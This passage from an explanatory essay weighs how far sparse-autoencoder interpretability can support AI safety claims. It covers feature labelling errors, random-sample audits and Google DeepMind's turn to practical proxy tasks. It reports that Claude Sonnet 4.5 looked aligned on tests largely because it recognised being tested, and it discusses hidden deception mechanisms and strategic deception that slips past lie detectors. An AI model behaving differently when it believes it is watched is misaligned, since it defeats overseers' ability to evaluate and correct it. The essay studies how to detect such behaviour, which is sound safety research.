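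Nanda suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. A search with 99.9% recall would cut a 10% risk to about 0.01%, which is about 200 times lower than the risk left by the search with 80% recall. Nanda does not expect interpretability or behavioural tests to reach that standard for superintelligent systems without a breakthrough.

### Labels that fail in context

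A wrong label damages a safety claim only when it makes a harmful feature look harmless. An auditor looking for deception would have been right to pass over the feature for the programming language Dart, even though it was mislabelled as web development. If a selector shortlists 80% of the dangerous features and readers dismiss one in five of those, they recognise only 64% of the total. The risk after an empty search is then 3.8% instead of 2.2%.

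Smith argues that some of these errors are unavoidable if people label each feature on its own, because a feature's meaning depends on how the network uses it. Smith studied how small Pythia models make verbs agree with nouns. Several features seemed to record whether the noun was singular or plural. But the text that most strongly activated them suggested something narrower, so someone who saw only those examples would have missed their role in verb agreement. A feature that seems to be about one harmless subject could likewise be used for something else.

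Testing labels by steering or ablation is the best answer to this objection, though a test covers only the situations in which someone runs it. If people use AI to test every feature in more situations, they need a reason to trust the AI doing the auditing, a concern Olah raised in 2023. Attempts to work around this problem could also make interpretability fail in the same cases as other safety methods. Olah wanted people to do the analysis without AI if at all possible, but saw possible value in having AI speed up the work while people verify the important parts. With 12 million labels, people would again need triage to choose those parts.

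### The features nobody has read

A random sample can test whether the unlabelled features are harmless. Suppose an auditor studies 3,000 features chosen at random and finds that all are harmless. If a share q of all features were harmful, the chance of this result would be

(1 − q)³⁰⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when q is about 0.1%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of the features are harmful. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.

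The work would take one person about three months. A limit of 0.1% would still allow up to 12,000 harmful features among 12 million, and researchers dramatically changed GPT-4o's behaviour by raising just one feature. If only one feature were harmful, the auditor would have to study 95% of the dictionary, or 11.4 million features, to have a 95% chance of finding it. The result also assumes that the auditor recognises every harmful feature in the sample. If the auditor recognises only half of them, the limit doubles to 24,000.

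A random sample is more useful as a check on a selector. An auditor can draw the sample from the features the selector rejected and look for any that should have been shortlisted. Finding even one dangerous feature would suggest that the selector rejected many more.

Tests of a model's behaviour may not reveal harm from unread features. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes a case in which such tests were misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it had become better at recognising that it was being tested. When researchers weakened its internal signal that it was being tested, the score rose to about 8%. They did not need to understand the rest of the model to find this, so partial knowledge of a model's internals can expose problems that behavioural tests miss.

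One commenter on Nanda's essay proposed that if people understand 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the 0.1% where a deception mechanism might be. This is the best reply to the worry about unlabelled features, because features that are switched off cannot do anything. At present, however, it would make the model much less capable. In the example reported earlier, replacing just one layer with a dictionary's reconstruction reduced a model's effective computing power by at least nine-tenths. Another commenter replied that researchers had never explained more than about 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models they had tried to explain.

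Another reply was that it is unclear what "understand" would mean. The exact strength of a well-labelled feature might carry information that its label omits, and thousands of small rules that each make sense might combine into something nobody foresaw. The proposal is a good standard for future work, but nobody can yet apply it to a capable model.

### Google DeepMind's turn to practical goals

After the results on harmful intent, the team at Google DeepMind gave less priority to research on sparse autoencoders. Nanda explained that the decision also reflected the failure of several other practical tests, including attempts to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Researchers kept finding new faults in the dictionaries, and most of the successes were contrived or involved discovering things. Nanda argued that if the dictionaries were a great advance, good uses should not have been so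 hard to find.

Smith and colleagues still expected sparse autoencoders to help in investigating mysterious failures, and thought that others should keep working on the method's limitations. But they no longer believed that a little more work would make models easy to understand, and suspected that the field had invested too much in the method.

By December 2025, Google DeepMind had turned this into a general approach. A project should start from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and find a *proxy task*, a measurable version of that problem in a current model. Researchers should try simple methods first, such as prompting or a linear probe, and use complicated ones only if those fail. The team regretted spending much of 2024 improving the accuracy and sparsity of its dictionaries, because it could not tell from better scores what the dictionaries were good for.

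The adjustment to Sonnet 4.5 was a good example of this approach. The best method used a single direction computed from one pair of contrasting prompts. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them. The team acknowledges that proxy tasks can also mislead. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a poor test and still miss strategic deception.

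This approach largely gives up on proving that no dangerous mechanism remains and concentrates on known behaviours, where partial understanding can be enough. Robert Wiblin, introducing a 2025 interview with Nanda, reported that Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. Google DeepMind's own, milder statement describes complete reverse engineering as one bet among several and does not rule out that more time and investment could make it work.

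Marks never expected to need a complete account, and argued that if interpretability will ever be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. On that view, weak results on practical tasks count against the whole field, not just sparse autoencoders.

Other groups moved in a similar direction in 2026. Anthropic's interpretability team put near-term safety work ahead of understanding models fully. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by researchers from more than a dozen institutions, lists the search for complete understanding and the practical approach among six research directions. It warns that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly, and says it is unclear whether current methods are good enough to detect the failures that behavioural tests miss.

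### Using features to find the unexpected

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain the weak results differently. Some tasks, such as detecting harmful intent or making a model talk about a chosen subject, start from a concept the researcher can name. Many good tools exist for these tasks, and a dictionary has a built-in disadvantage because its reconstruction contains less information than the model's activity. In other tasks, the researcher has a question and wants to know which concept answers it. Peng and colleagues argue that dictionaries are especially good at this because they list possible concepts before anyone has to think of them.

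Suppose a newspaper wants to know what makes readers click on a headline. A researcher can compute the features of thousands of headlines, find the few whose activity best predicts clicks, and label only those. The labels might be "surprise" or "references to protests", which are familiar ideas, but the researcher didn't have to guess them beforehand. The same procedure works if the outcome is a model's misbehaviour instead of a click, and Peng and colleagues list auditing and safety among their intended uses.

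The distinction fits much of the evidence. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers on 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a name belonged to a basketball player, and found no consistent advantage from using features. Each question started from a known concept. Smith and colleagues, by contrast, found features useful for discovering flaws in their own data. They quickly saw that harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. They removed these differences, which may even have helped the linear probe perform best in the later comparison.

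But while features can be useful for discovery, other methods may work as well. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried using features to find misleading patterns and poor-quality data, and got similar results with simpler methods. Marks reports that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to features in the hidden-objective audit. Peng and colleagues' argument, published at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026, rests mainly on a contrast between two groups of tasks. A direct comparison with other ways of generating hypotheses would test it better.

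If the argument is right, auditors have a good reason to label part of a dictionary. A feature that predicts misbehaviour can suggest a cause nobody had considered, which the auditor can then test by steering or ablating the feature. The test may confirm a mechanism or help explain a known behaviour better. Neither result would show that the model is safe, because an auditor cannot tell from the number of unexpected problems found how many are left.
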